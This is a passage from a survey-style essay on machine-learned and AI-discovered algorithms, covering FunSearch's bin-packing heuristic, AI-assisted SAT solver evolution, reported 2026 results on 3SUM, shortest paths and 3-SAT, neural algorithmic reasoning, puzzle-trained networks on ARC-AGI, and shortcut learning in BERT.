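Online bin packing means putting items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time and must stay where they are put. A classical heuristic called best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch searched for a function that scores every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Best fit is the simplest version, and FunSearch's starting program was of this kind:

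```
def heuristic(item, bins):      # bins = free space in each bin
    return -(bins - item)       # less space left over, higher score
```

The prompts showed the model functions of this form and asked for improvements. For an item of size s and a bin with free space b, one function it produced amounts to this:

```
most bins:                          score = 1000 − b × (b − s)
the bin with the least free space:  score = s × [1000 − b × (b − s)] − (b − s)⁴
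```

FunSearch found this function for a standard collection of instances in which bins hold 150 and items have sizes from 20 to 100. In effect, the function uses the tightest bin only if little space would go to waste. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the bins have 50, 60 and 150 units free. The bins score 10,000, −200 and −15,500, so the item goes into the first bin, as it would under best fit. If the first bin had 55 units free, it would score −43,625, and the item would go into the second bin instead. This leaves a gap of 20, which can still take the smallest item, whereas best fit would have left a gap of 15, too small for any item.

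The best heuristic that FunSearch found for this collection used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum on instances with 120 items, compared with 5.81% for best fit. With 1,000 items the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, even though the search had used only small instances.

The code also shows a weakness that these scores don't. Measuring the same items and bins in units a tenth the size makes every number ten times larger but leaves the problem unchanged. Best fit makes the same choices as before, but in the first example the new rule now gives the tightest bin −119,600,000 and the second bin −119,000, so it puts the item in a different bin. The constant 1000 and the fourth power suit this collection and have no general justification. This fits Sim and colleagues' finding that several simple classical heuristics outperformed FunSearch's. A heuristic written by a network can fail out of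 distribution just as a network can, but here a few lines of arithmetic show why.

### Rewriting a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, used language models to improve entire SAT solvers, which contain tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. The best SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a backtracking search that works out which guesses caused each dead end and adds a clause to rule out that combination. If the solver has guessed that x, y and z are true, and x and z alone lead to a contradiction, it adds "not-x or not-z" and never tries that pair again, whatever the value of y.

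SATLUTION's language models edited the code, and other programs compiled each version, checked its answers and measured its speed. A satisfying assignment is easy to check, and for an unsatisfiable formula the solver has to write out a proof that a separate program can verify. These checks would probably reject a faster version that sometimes gave wrong answers.

SATLUTION's solvers outperformed the human-designed complete solvers that won the 2025 SAT Competition on that year's instances, although the language models had worked only with the 2024 instances. This is a much better result than that of learned solvers such as QuerySAT, which lost to a simple local search on random formulas and cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. However, SATLUTION started from excellent code that people had written, so the result shows that language models can improve a strong solver, but not that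 they could have invented one.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

In October 2026, language models improved on algorithms that people had considered close to the best possible. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers, fixes one of them and searches the rest from both ends. If the numbers are −7, −3, 1, 2, 5 and 9, and the method fixes −7, the other two must add up to 7. The outermost pair, −3 and 9, gives 6, which is too small, so the method replaces −3 with the next number up. The new pair, 1 and 9, gives 10, which is too large, so it replaces 9 with the next number down. That gives 1 and 5, which add up to 6, so it replaces 1 with 2, and 2 and 5 add up to 7. Each search takes at most n steps and there are n numbers to fix, so the method takes about n² steps in total.

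All-pairs shortest paths asks for the distance between every two nodes of a graph. The standard program fits in three lines:

```
for each node k:
    for each pair of nodes i, j:
        dist(i,j) = the smaller of dist(i,j) and dist(i,k) + dist(k,j)
```

This takes about n³ steps. Researchers had found slightly faster methods for both problems, but none that lowered the exponent, and most believed no such method existed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed this. His main reason was that many people had tried and failed. He thought there was a better reason to believe SAT is hard, because if SAT were in P, every problem in NP would be too, but he knew of no comparable argument for 3SUM.

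*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in a graph, when the inputs are whole numbers of moderate size. Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

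The central algorithm solves a different problem. Suppose N people each speak some of D languages, and we want to know how many languages each pair on a list shares. One method checks all D languages for every pair on the list. Another uses matrix multiplication to find the answers for all N² pairs at once, including pairs not on the list. If D is 100 and the list contains a tenth of all pairs, the first method takes about 10N² steps and the second about N². The new algorithm takes about 0.75N² steps, ignoring constant factors, which is fewer than it would take to write down the full table of answers.

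It does this by pruning a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits a matrix product into ever smaller products until only single multiplications remain. The new algorithm skips every branch that isn't used to compute a requested answer. This noticeably reduces the number of multiplications if the list of requested answers is short enough, because each answer in Coppersmith's method uses one multiplication of its own and shares the rest with many others. Skipping branches would save little in most other fast methods, where different answers use different multiplications.

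Other researchers had already shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into the language-pairs problem, mostly to argue that it must be hard. Once it had a faster algorithm, the same translations gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of related problems, including a standard way of comparing RNA structures. Translations in the opposite direction don't help. For example, it is still open whether a program can lower the exponent of 2 for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane.

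### A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Before then, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307^n steps on n variables, and decades of work had lowered the base by smaller and smaller amounts. The new algorithms are subexponential, meaning their running time eventually grows more slowly than c^n for any c above 1. Both also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding one. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, after writing 14 million tokens.

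These algorithms don't run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that they also don't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT takes so many variables that the gain disappears. In a 2026 post there, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, he predicts that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

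### Whether anyone will run these algorithms

For a list of a billion numbers, replacing n² with n^1.9992 would reduce the number of steps by 1.6%. For a road map with a million junctions, replacing n³ with n^2.9995 would reduce it by 0.7%. The number of steps would be halved only for a list of about 10^376 numbers or a map with about 10^602 junctions. These estimates leave out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Their language-pairs algorithm also requires N to be at least D^18, so the example with 100 languages would need 10^36 people.

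OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is no more practical. According to Szeider's analysis, it saves nothing on any formula a computer could store, and Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat CDCL. For solving real instances, SATLUTION's code is therefore more useful than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Better exponents may follow, but so far nobody has a reason to replace a working program with this algorithm.

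The results matter because they show that the old limits were not real. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives an older example. For travelling salesman problems in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, people had known since 1976 how to guarantee a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length. In 2020 a team lowered that factor by 10^−36. The improvement is too small to matter in practice, but it showed that 1.5 was not the limit. Gasarch now suggests n^1.5 as the conjectured limit for 3SUM, "at least until AI gives" something slightly better.

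AI has also proved limits on what algorithms can achieve. OpenAI's results of October 2026, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the guarantees of Raghavendra's method or Goemans and Williamson's.

This result weakens one argument against working on solved problems, because shortest paths seemed as thoroughly solved as any problem in computer science and a better algorithm still existed. But it does little to support the case for learned solvers. The improvement is an algorithm with a proof, and it came from a language model that can do mathematics, not from a network trained to output shortest paths, so a critic who objects to training networks on 3SUM instances can accept all of these results.

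### Simpler proofs

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present the details, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, but he had none. Similarly, the page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has the label "Human understanding: some parts".

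People soon began to produce simpler and clearer proofs. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted their own proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, which were simpler but gave slower algorithms. A month later, Cook (2026) described a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Claude's original proof for 3SUM and shortest paths rederived known results, used more algebra than it needed and gave only a randomised algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed the randomness and wrote an account that readers from outside the field can follow.

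This work was possible because the models had given a reason for every step of their method. O'Donnell and Kintali could start from a written argument, whereas Minton and colleagues had to run experiments to find the min-conflicts heuristic inside the Hubble network. The critics' complaint that networks give answers instead of explanations is much weaker here, though the explanations still took human effort.

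People also supplied much of the idea behind the 3SUM result. Vassilevska Williams had suspected for years that pruning a matrix multiplication method in this way would work, and in 2023 one of her students wrote up their failed attempts with other methods. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave those notes and Coppersmith's paper to two publicly available Claude models. Each found a fast algorithm for the language-pairs problem with two prompts in less than an hour and a half. She chose these documents with hindsight and ran the test only once on each model. But when she left out the notes, both models failed at the first step in all three attempts.

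## Whether training on solved problems helps elsewhere

People who train a network on Sudoku or shortest paths often hope that something will carry over to problems nobody has solved, since the training doesn't produce a new algorithm. They either reuse the trained weights on another task or retrain the same network design on it from scratch. Success with one approach isn't evidence that the other will work, because a design can work well on many tasks even if the weights it learned from Sudoku are useless for anything else.

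### Teaching a network an algorithm

The most developed plan for reusing weights is neural algorithmic reasoning. Veličković and Blundell proposed it in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) as a way to run classical algorithms on data they can't take as input. They illustrate the difficulty with a 1955 study in which Harris and Ross looked for the bottlenecks of a railway network. Harris and Ross drew the network as a graph and gave each stretch of track a single number, its capacity. An exact algorithm can find the bottleneck of such a graph, but they admitted that judging a track's capacity was "to a considerable extent, an art". If the capacities are wrong, the algorithm may not find the real railway's bottleneck.

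Route-finding has the same weakness. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the fastest route if every road has one known travel time. Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth. The second averages 28 minutes, so a program that uses average times picks it, even for a driver who has to catch a train in 40 minutes. Traffic data might show which kind of day it is, but the algorithm has no input for that information.

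Veličković and Blundell's recipe has three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the algorithm on made-up graphs. An encoder turns each road's length into a list of numbers, a processor updates these lists as the algorithm would update distances, and a decoder reads off the route.
2. Replace the encoder with one that takes raw traffic data, and the decoder with one that produces whatever output the user needs.
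3. Train the new encoder and decoder on real journeys, but leave the processor's weights as they are.

In the first step, the network usually learns from the algorithm's intermediate results as well as its answers. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, for example, finds distances from a starting point S by repeating one update:

```
distance(v) = the smaller of distance(v) and
              the smallest distance(u) + length(u,v) over v's neighbours u
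```

If S–A has length 4, S–B has length 1 and B–A has length 2, the algorithm puts A at distance 4 from S after one round and at distance 3 after two, because the second round finds the route through B. A graph neural network suits this algorithm because its nodes also collect messages from their neighbours in rounds.

The recipe gives up the algorithm's guarantee because the processor only approximates the algorithm. Vlastelica and colleagues' method ran Dijkstra's algorithm itself, so its search was exact, but their network had to reduce each tile of terrain to one number. The data determine which loss matters more. Veličković and Blundell's best evidence for their recipe comes from reinforcement learning. When data were scarce, a network that imitated a planning algorithm compared favourably with one that applied the algorithm directly to estimated inputs.

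*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) tests how well networks imitate 30 textbook algorithms, including sorting, searching and shortest paths. Networks typically train on instances with 16 items and are tested on instances with 64. *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) improved results on the benchmark by giving the network access to its training examples while it solves a new one. But every CLRS task already has an exact algorithm and clean inputs, so a high score doesn't show that imitating algorithms helps on raw data.

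### From one algorithm to another

*How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?* (Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learning one algorithm helps a network learn a similar one. One pair was Prim's algorithm, which connects all nodes using the links with the lowest total weight, and Dijkstra's. Both repeatedly take the node with the lowest score from a queue and update its neighbours, and they differ mainly in how they calculate the score. The other pair was finding the path whose narrowest link is as wide as possible and finding the most reliable path, where the chance of getting through is the product of the links' chances.

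The networks saw every intermediate step of the first algorithm in each pair, but only inputs and answers for the second. They trained on graphs with 20 nodes. The table shows how often they named the wrong previous node on a path in graphs with 100 nodes:

| How the network learned the second algorithm | Dijkstra | Most reliable path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 39% | 76% |
| With the first algorithm's processor, frozen | 90% | 67% |
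| With that processor, trained further | 96% | 77% |
| With that processor, frozen, plus a new one | 78% | 79% |
| Both algorithms at the same time | 28% | 27% |

Reusing weights from one algorithm for another mostly hurt performance, but training on both together improved it a great deal. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that good weights for one algorithm are not close to good weights for another, even when the algorithms look similar. Joint training avoids this problem because it optimizes the weights for both algorithms from the start.

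The figures come from the more flexible of two network designs. The simpler design, trained from scratch, had an error rate of 19% on Dijkstra's algorithm, lower than any in that column. So the gain on Dijkstra's algorithm may only have made up for a weakness of the flexible design. On the most reliable path problem, joint training helped both designs.

This counts against the hope that work on solved problems will be useful later. Joint training needs data from the target task from the start, so nobody can train the network on shortest paths now and choose its use later. The result doesn't refute Veličković and Blundell's recipe, though, because it keeps the same algorithm and changes only the data.

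### From toy graphs to blood vessels

In *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2023) applied a version of the recipe to real data. They trained a network on two problems, maximum flow and minimum cut. Maximum flow means sending as much as possible from one node to another through links of limited capacity. Minimum cut means finding the set of links with the lowest total capacity whose removal separates the two nodes. The largest flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. The training graphs had 16 nodes. On 64-node graphs, their best design had an average error in total flow of 7.86 when trained only on maximum flow and 0.34 when trained on both problems.

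They then froze the processor and used it on three maps of blood vessels in the brain. The task was to label each vessel as a capillary, a vein or an artery. A vessel's width would make this much easier, but the data gave only its length, its curvature and the distance between its ends. Numeroso and colleagues trained new encoders on a small synthetic vessel map, ran one step of the imitated algorithm on the real maps, and passed the results to an ordinary graph neural network as extra inputs. The table gives its accuracy averaged over the three labels, so guessing would score 33%:

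| Extra inputs | 3.1 million vessels | 2.2 million vessels | 5.8 million vessels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 81.8% | 59.3% |
| Node2Vec | 68.6% | 84.8% | 67.4% |
| Network trained on flow | 67.3% | 82.5% | 67.7% |
| Network trained on flow and cut | 70.2% | 85.6% | 68.1% |

Node2Vec is the important control because it describes each node by taking random walks around it and uses no information about flow. The algorithm-trained network beat it by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, so most of the 8.8-point gain on the largest map came from information about each vessel's surroundings, which Node2Vec also supplies. With a simple linear classifier in place of the graph neural network, Node2Vec scored higher on one of the maps, 71.9% to 67.3%.

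On the other hand, Node2Vec had trained on the vessel maps themselves, while the processor had trained only on graphs with 16 nodes. It is impressive that the processor's weights helped at all on a graph with millions of links. A frozen processor with random weights would have been another good control, because it too would gather information from neighbouring vessels. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the small remaining lead came from what the processor had learned about flow.

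### Between related problems and puzzle collections

Weights might carry over more easily between two problems on the same graph. Krylova and Phillipson (2025), in *Unsupervised learning with GNNs for QUBO-based combinatorial optimization*, tried this with maximum cut and maximum independent set, using the network that Schuetz and colleagues introduced. The network handled maximum cut well, but for independent sets it returned no nodes once each node had more than seven neighbours.

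The formula the network minimises suggests why. If the penalty for each linked pair is 2 and every node's number starts near 0.5, slightly lowering the number for a node with 20 neighbours reduces the penalties by about 20 times as much as it reduces the reward. Training therefore pushes all the numbers towards 0 before they separate into nodes to keep and nodes to leave out.

Krylova and Phillipson first solved maximum cut on the graph, then used the list of numbers the network had learned for each node as the starting point for finding an independent set. This is reasonable because a good cut leaves few links within each group. For most graphs, the network stopped returning empty sets. On dense graphs, however, many of its answers contained linked nodes and so were not independent sets. The running time also increased because the program had to solve two problems. Replacing the network's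 layers with GraphSAGE worked better on dense graphs, and the transfer then added nothing. The method reuses what the network learned about one graph on that same graph, so the results provide little evidence about new graphs.

Networks trained on one collection of Sudoku puzzles can also solve ordinary Sudoku puzzles from other collections. In *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026) tested a copy of Wang and colleagues' HRM, trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, on 100 handmade puzzles from the Japanese publisher Nikoli. It solved 98 of them without retraining, compared with 55% of the Sudoku-Extreme test set. They checked that none of the 100 was in Sudoku-Extreme.

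Handmade puzzles need little search. On the ones it solved, the network converged on the answer after an average of 3.3 rounds, compared with 5.6 for a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. The rules and grid size were also the same, so the handmade puzzles were easier instances of the problem the network had already learned.

### Puzzle training for language models

A benefit would be more valuable in language models. Logic puzzles suit reinforcement learning because they are easy to generate and check. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on about 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave", and B says "A and I are the same kind". If A were a knave, B would be a knight who had said something false, which is impossible. So A must be the knight and B the knave.

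After this training, the model's score rose by 125% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains. Models of this size solve few AIME problems to begin with, so more than doubling the score means solving only a modest number of extra problems.

*Enigmata* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) did something similar on a larger scale, with generators and checkers for 36 kinds of puzzle. Adding the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a ByteDance model with 200 billion weights, improved its results in mathematics and science. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators, but these cover algebra and arithmetic as well as games and logic. If a model trains on the whole collection and gets better at mathematics, the improvement may come from the algebra and arithmetic rather than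 the puzzles.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious doubt. It trained another 7-billion-weight model from the Qwen2.5 family on mathematics problems but gave rewards at random. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The effect mostly didn't appear in Llama and OLMo models.

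Xie and colleagues' model came from the same family as the one that improved with random rewards, so its gains don't show that knights and knaves puzzles taught it anything about mathematics. A convincing test would use several families of models and include a run with random rewards. Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, that mathematics, code and science improved easily after training in other domains, while logic improved much only after training on logic. Gains in mathematics after training on puzzles may therefore not depend on anything specific to puzzles.

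### Simple data before text

The case is stronger for training on simple artificial data before a language model sees any text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues first trained models on strings of brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket later. A short program can check such a string in one pass, but a model that predicts the next bracket must track which ones are still open. Sentences contain similar long-range links, such as the one between a subject and its verb.

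A model with a billion weights, trained first on strings of brackets and then on text, predicted text as accurately as a model trained only on text, with 33% fewer training tokens in total. The bracket strings helped more than an equal amount of additional text, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Artificial languages with nested structure helped more than others, which suggests that the model was learning something specific and not just adjusting its weights to a sensible range.

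*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick and colleagues, 2025) tested which pretrained layers produce the benefit in small transformers by copying only some of them into a new model. The attention layers, which move information between positions, often accounted for most of the benefit.

These are the clearest cases of weights from a solved problem helping elsewhere. Unlike in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, all the weights are then trained on a huge amount of new data, and the solved problem only has to provide a better starting point. The main uncertainty is whether an early advantage lasts through much longer training. Hu and colleagues' model was trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, while leading language models are trained on trillions.

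### Retraining the Sudoku designs on ARC-AGI

The most prominent test of a design is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that no classical algorithm solves. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as reflecting it from left to right, and apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version.

HRM and TRM, the networks that refine a Sudoku answer over many rounds, were both successful when their designers retrained them on ARC. The table shows the scores that Jolicoeur-Martineau gives, with two attempts per test grid on ARC:

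| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with a fixed table of weights | 87.4% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

Refinement helped on both kinds of puzzle. TRM is better evidence than HRM that a lesson from Sudoku carried over to ARC. Wang and colleagues presented HRM's results on Sudoku, mazes and ARC together, so ARC may have influenced HRM's design. Jolicoeur-Martineau chose most of TRM's features through experiments on Sudoku. But the fixed table, which helped on Sudoku and failed on mazes, lowers TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score by 15 points.

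Later versions have done a little better. Mohamud and Ravanelli's random-order network reached 47.4% on ARC-AGI-1. Large language models are still far ahead, and the March survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the best above 96%. The small networks are interesting because of their size, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM won the 2025 first prize for a paper.

### What produced the ARC scores

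ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, put into the same refinement loop, came within about five points of HRM, so the brain-like hierarchy contributed little (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*). Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found the same on Sudoku in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model: A Critical Supplementary Material*.

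The loop contributed much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from looping during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Extra training could explain some of this, because the program adjusts the weights after every round.

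TRM behaves similarly. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) checked its answers after each step and found that 38.25% were correct after the first step and 40.5% after the last. Mohamud and Ravanelli's network scored 45.8% with two rounds and 47.4% with 32. Running a network for longer can make a large difference on Sudoku, so the same design apparently helps on ARC for another reason.

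TRM's score also depends on the number of runs. The official score comes from running the network on 1,000 altered versions of each test grid, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and taking a vote among the answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that a single run on the original grid scored 29.25%, compared with 40% for the vote.

### Data from the test tasks

According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), the training data for these networks includes the example pairs of the test tasks. Each task has its own identifier, which the network converts into a list of numbers adjusted during training. At test time, the network receives only a grid and the task's identifier, not the example pairs. Training must therefore have stored the task's rule in the weights and in those numbers.

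This isn't cheating, because the answers to the test grids are not in the training data, but it does mean the network can't attempt a new task until someone has trained it on that task's examples. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM the wrong identifiers, it solved nothing. This is unsurprising, because the network has no other information about which rule to apply.

ARC Prize measured how much HRM's score depended on training tasks outside the test. HRM scored 41% after training on examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 in the test, and 31% after training on only those 400. About three quarters of the score therefore didn't depend on the other 560 tasks. ARC Prize suspects that training on one task at a time would still give about 21%. In a later review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize says that networks like TRM do all their significant task-specific training at test time.

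The identifiers also make the networks larger than they seem. TRM has 7 million weights, but it also stores 512 numbers for each altered version of each task. With 960 tasks and about 1,000 versions of each, that comes to roughly 490 million numbers. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this memory can be more than 30 times the size of the network and presents a way to cut it by over 90%. Zhao's system reached 84% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its method included programs that generate and check new examples for every ARC-AGI-2 training task. This large improvement relies on data made specially for ARC, not on anything learned from Sudoku.

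Some knowledge carries over from one ARC task to another. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) studied a different network that had trained on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks. For each new task, the paper adjusted only the numbers attached to the task's identifier, which make up less than 0.01% of the network's parameters. This solved over 13% of the ARC-AGI-1 test tasks and 34% of a simpler collection, so the frozen weights must already have contained many of the necessary operations. The paper concludes that such networks mostly combine functions present in their training tasks, and that they can fail on even simple tasks that require other functions.

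### Repeated layers in language models

Repeating layers also works for language. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converts an existing language model, Qwen3-1.7B, into one that applies the same layers several times. On most benchmarks, the converted model beat the original after both had trained further on the same data. With equal computation per answer, a looped model also came close to an ordinary one with 3.9 billion weights on mathematics and reading, but it was weaker on factual knowledge. This makes sense if repetition adds computation without adding room to store facts.

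Experiments on Sudoku were only partly responsible for this. ARC Prize notes that HRM's refinement loop resembles the Universal Transformer, which combined repeated layers with a learned stopping rule years earlier. The puzzle experiments popularized the idea and showed which parts of it were unnecessary, but researchers could have tried it on language models without those experiments.

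## What trained solvers have learned, and whether they replace understanding

The critics' complaint about understanding would stand even if learned solvers were as fast and accurate as classical programs, because people could still build one and get results on a problem without understanding it. Testing this complaint requires some idea of what understanding is good for. Someone who understands a method should be able to:

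- predict which instances it will fail on;
- guarantee something about its answers;
- adapt it when a rule changes;
- explain it well enough for someone else to carry it out.

Norvig's Sudoku program does well on most of these. It never misses a solution, and a patient reader could carry out its steps on paper. If a puzzle also requires each long diagonal to contain every digit once, a programmer can add the two diagonals to the program's list of rows, columns and boxes, while the owner of a Sudoku network has to retrain it on puzzles already solved under the new rule. The program does worst on prediction, since Norvig found its slowest grid by running a million of them rather than by working out which would be slow.

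Some learned systems also produce rules that people can read and edit. Defresne and colleagues' network produced a list of the 810 pairs of squares that must differ, and anyone who wants the diagonal rule can add the 54 missing pairs by hand. The complaint therefore applies to networks that produce solutions directly, not to learning in general.

Chris Wellons, in *You might not need machine learning*, gives a small example of a network that someone used where a formula would do. A video showed simulated cars that drove round a track using a three-layer neural network, with five sensors measuring the distance to the nearest wall. Wellons replaced the network with two lines and needed only three of the sensors:

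```
steering = C0 × (distance on the left diagonal − distance on the right diagonal)
throttle = C1 × distance straight ahead
```

The car turns towards the side with more room and slows down as it approaches a wall. Wellons can "confidently reason about the entire range of possible inputs", and a reader can find a failure without running the simulation. If a car drives down the exact middle of a road that ends in a T-junction, the two diagonal distances are equal, so it never steers. It slows down, but the simulation has a minimum speed, so it hits the wall.

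Wellons chose C0 and C1 by trying random values and watching the cars, so some learning from experience remained. He sympathises with people who use a network for fun, and his scepticism is about professional work.

### High scores from shortcuts

A network can score almost perfectly on a test without having learned the method its makers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using very simple logic problems that are a form of Horn-SAT. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asks whether another statement follows. Finding the answer takes at most six rounds of deduction.

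Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. They first set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of deduction. This version solved every problem that needed at most ten rounds, so BERT is large enough for the task.

They then trained BERT in the normal way on problems generated by one of two methods. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "answers first" method decides which statements are true, then picks random facts and rules that fit. Either method can generate every possible problem. The table shows accuracy by the number of rounds needed:

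| Trained on | Tested on | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The laws of logic are the same in both sets, so a network that had learned them would have done about equally well on each. After training on a mixture of the two sets, BERT did well on both, but its accuracy on six-round problems still fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method.

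BERT had learned to use statistical clues. Adding a rule can make more statements follow but never fewer, so "yes" is a more common answer when there are many rules. In the rules-first set, the answer was "yes" for half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this clue from most of the training set by balancing the answers at each number of rules. BERT's accuracy on six-round, answers-first problems then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

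Removing all such clues isn't practical, because they predict the answer better in combination. Among problems with 15 facts, the answer was "yes" 90.8% of the time. Among those that also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length, it was "yes" 99.1% of the time, and making "yes" and "no" equally common for that one combination would require generating at least 55 times as many problems.

BERT is old and small, and it saw only the final answers in training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that transformers can only pick up statistics. In its simplest task, each bit in a row has a next value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. This gives eight cases, and training hides at least one. The hidden case still affects later steps, so the rest of the data can reveal it. A transformer scored 96.7% when training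 traced errors back through its own intermediate predictions, and 63.1% when it had no intermediate steps. So training can teach a network a rule that no example shows directly, but an ordinary test score doesn't reveal whether this has happened.

A stricter test is to search for instances that the network gets wrong. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) does this for NeuroSAT, the graph neural network for satisfiability. The method starts from a formula with a known solution and adds or removes entries in its clauses. The formula stays satisfiable as long as the solution makes at least one entry in every clause true, so it doesn't have to be solved again.

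Changing 0.2% of the entries made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so harmful changes are rare, but a search that uses the network's gradients finds them quickly. Further training on altered formulas raised accuracy under attack only from 50% to 54%. Another network predicts whether a tour below a given length exists. When one did, adding five well-chosen stops usually made the network's prediction wrong.

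A complete solver may take longer on an altered formula, but it will still give the right answer. This difference may not matter much to a delivery company, because customers don't choose their addresses to mislead the software. It matters more in chip verification, where one wrong answer can let a faulty design through. These tests used older networks, and newer ones may be more robust.

### A network that learned the greedy rule

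Researchers sometimes find that a network has learned a method they already knew. Wu and colleagues examined LTFT, which builds an independent set one node at a time. On most random graphs with at least 30 links per node, it chose the node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of its steps, as the greedy algorithm always does. Where LTFT departed from this rule more often, it did worse than the greedy algorithm.

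Most of the other solvers don't choose nodes one by one, so there is no sequence of choices to compare. Wu and colleagues therefore invented a method called serialization, which puts a finished set in the order a greedy algorithm would prefer. It takes the member with the fewest neighbours in the remaining graph, checks whether any node outside the set has fewer, then deletes the member and its neighbours and repeats.

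Suppose five nodes form a chain, A–B–C–D–E, and a solver returns the set B and D. Serialization starts with B, which breaks the greedy rule because B has two neighbours while A and E have only one each. Deleting A, B and C leaves D and E with one neighbour each, so taking D follows the rule. The set therefore scores one out of two, while the best set, A, C and E, scores three out of three.

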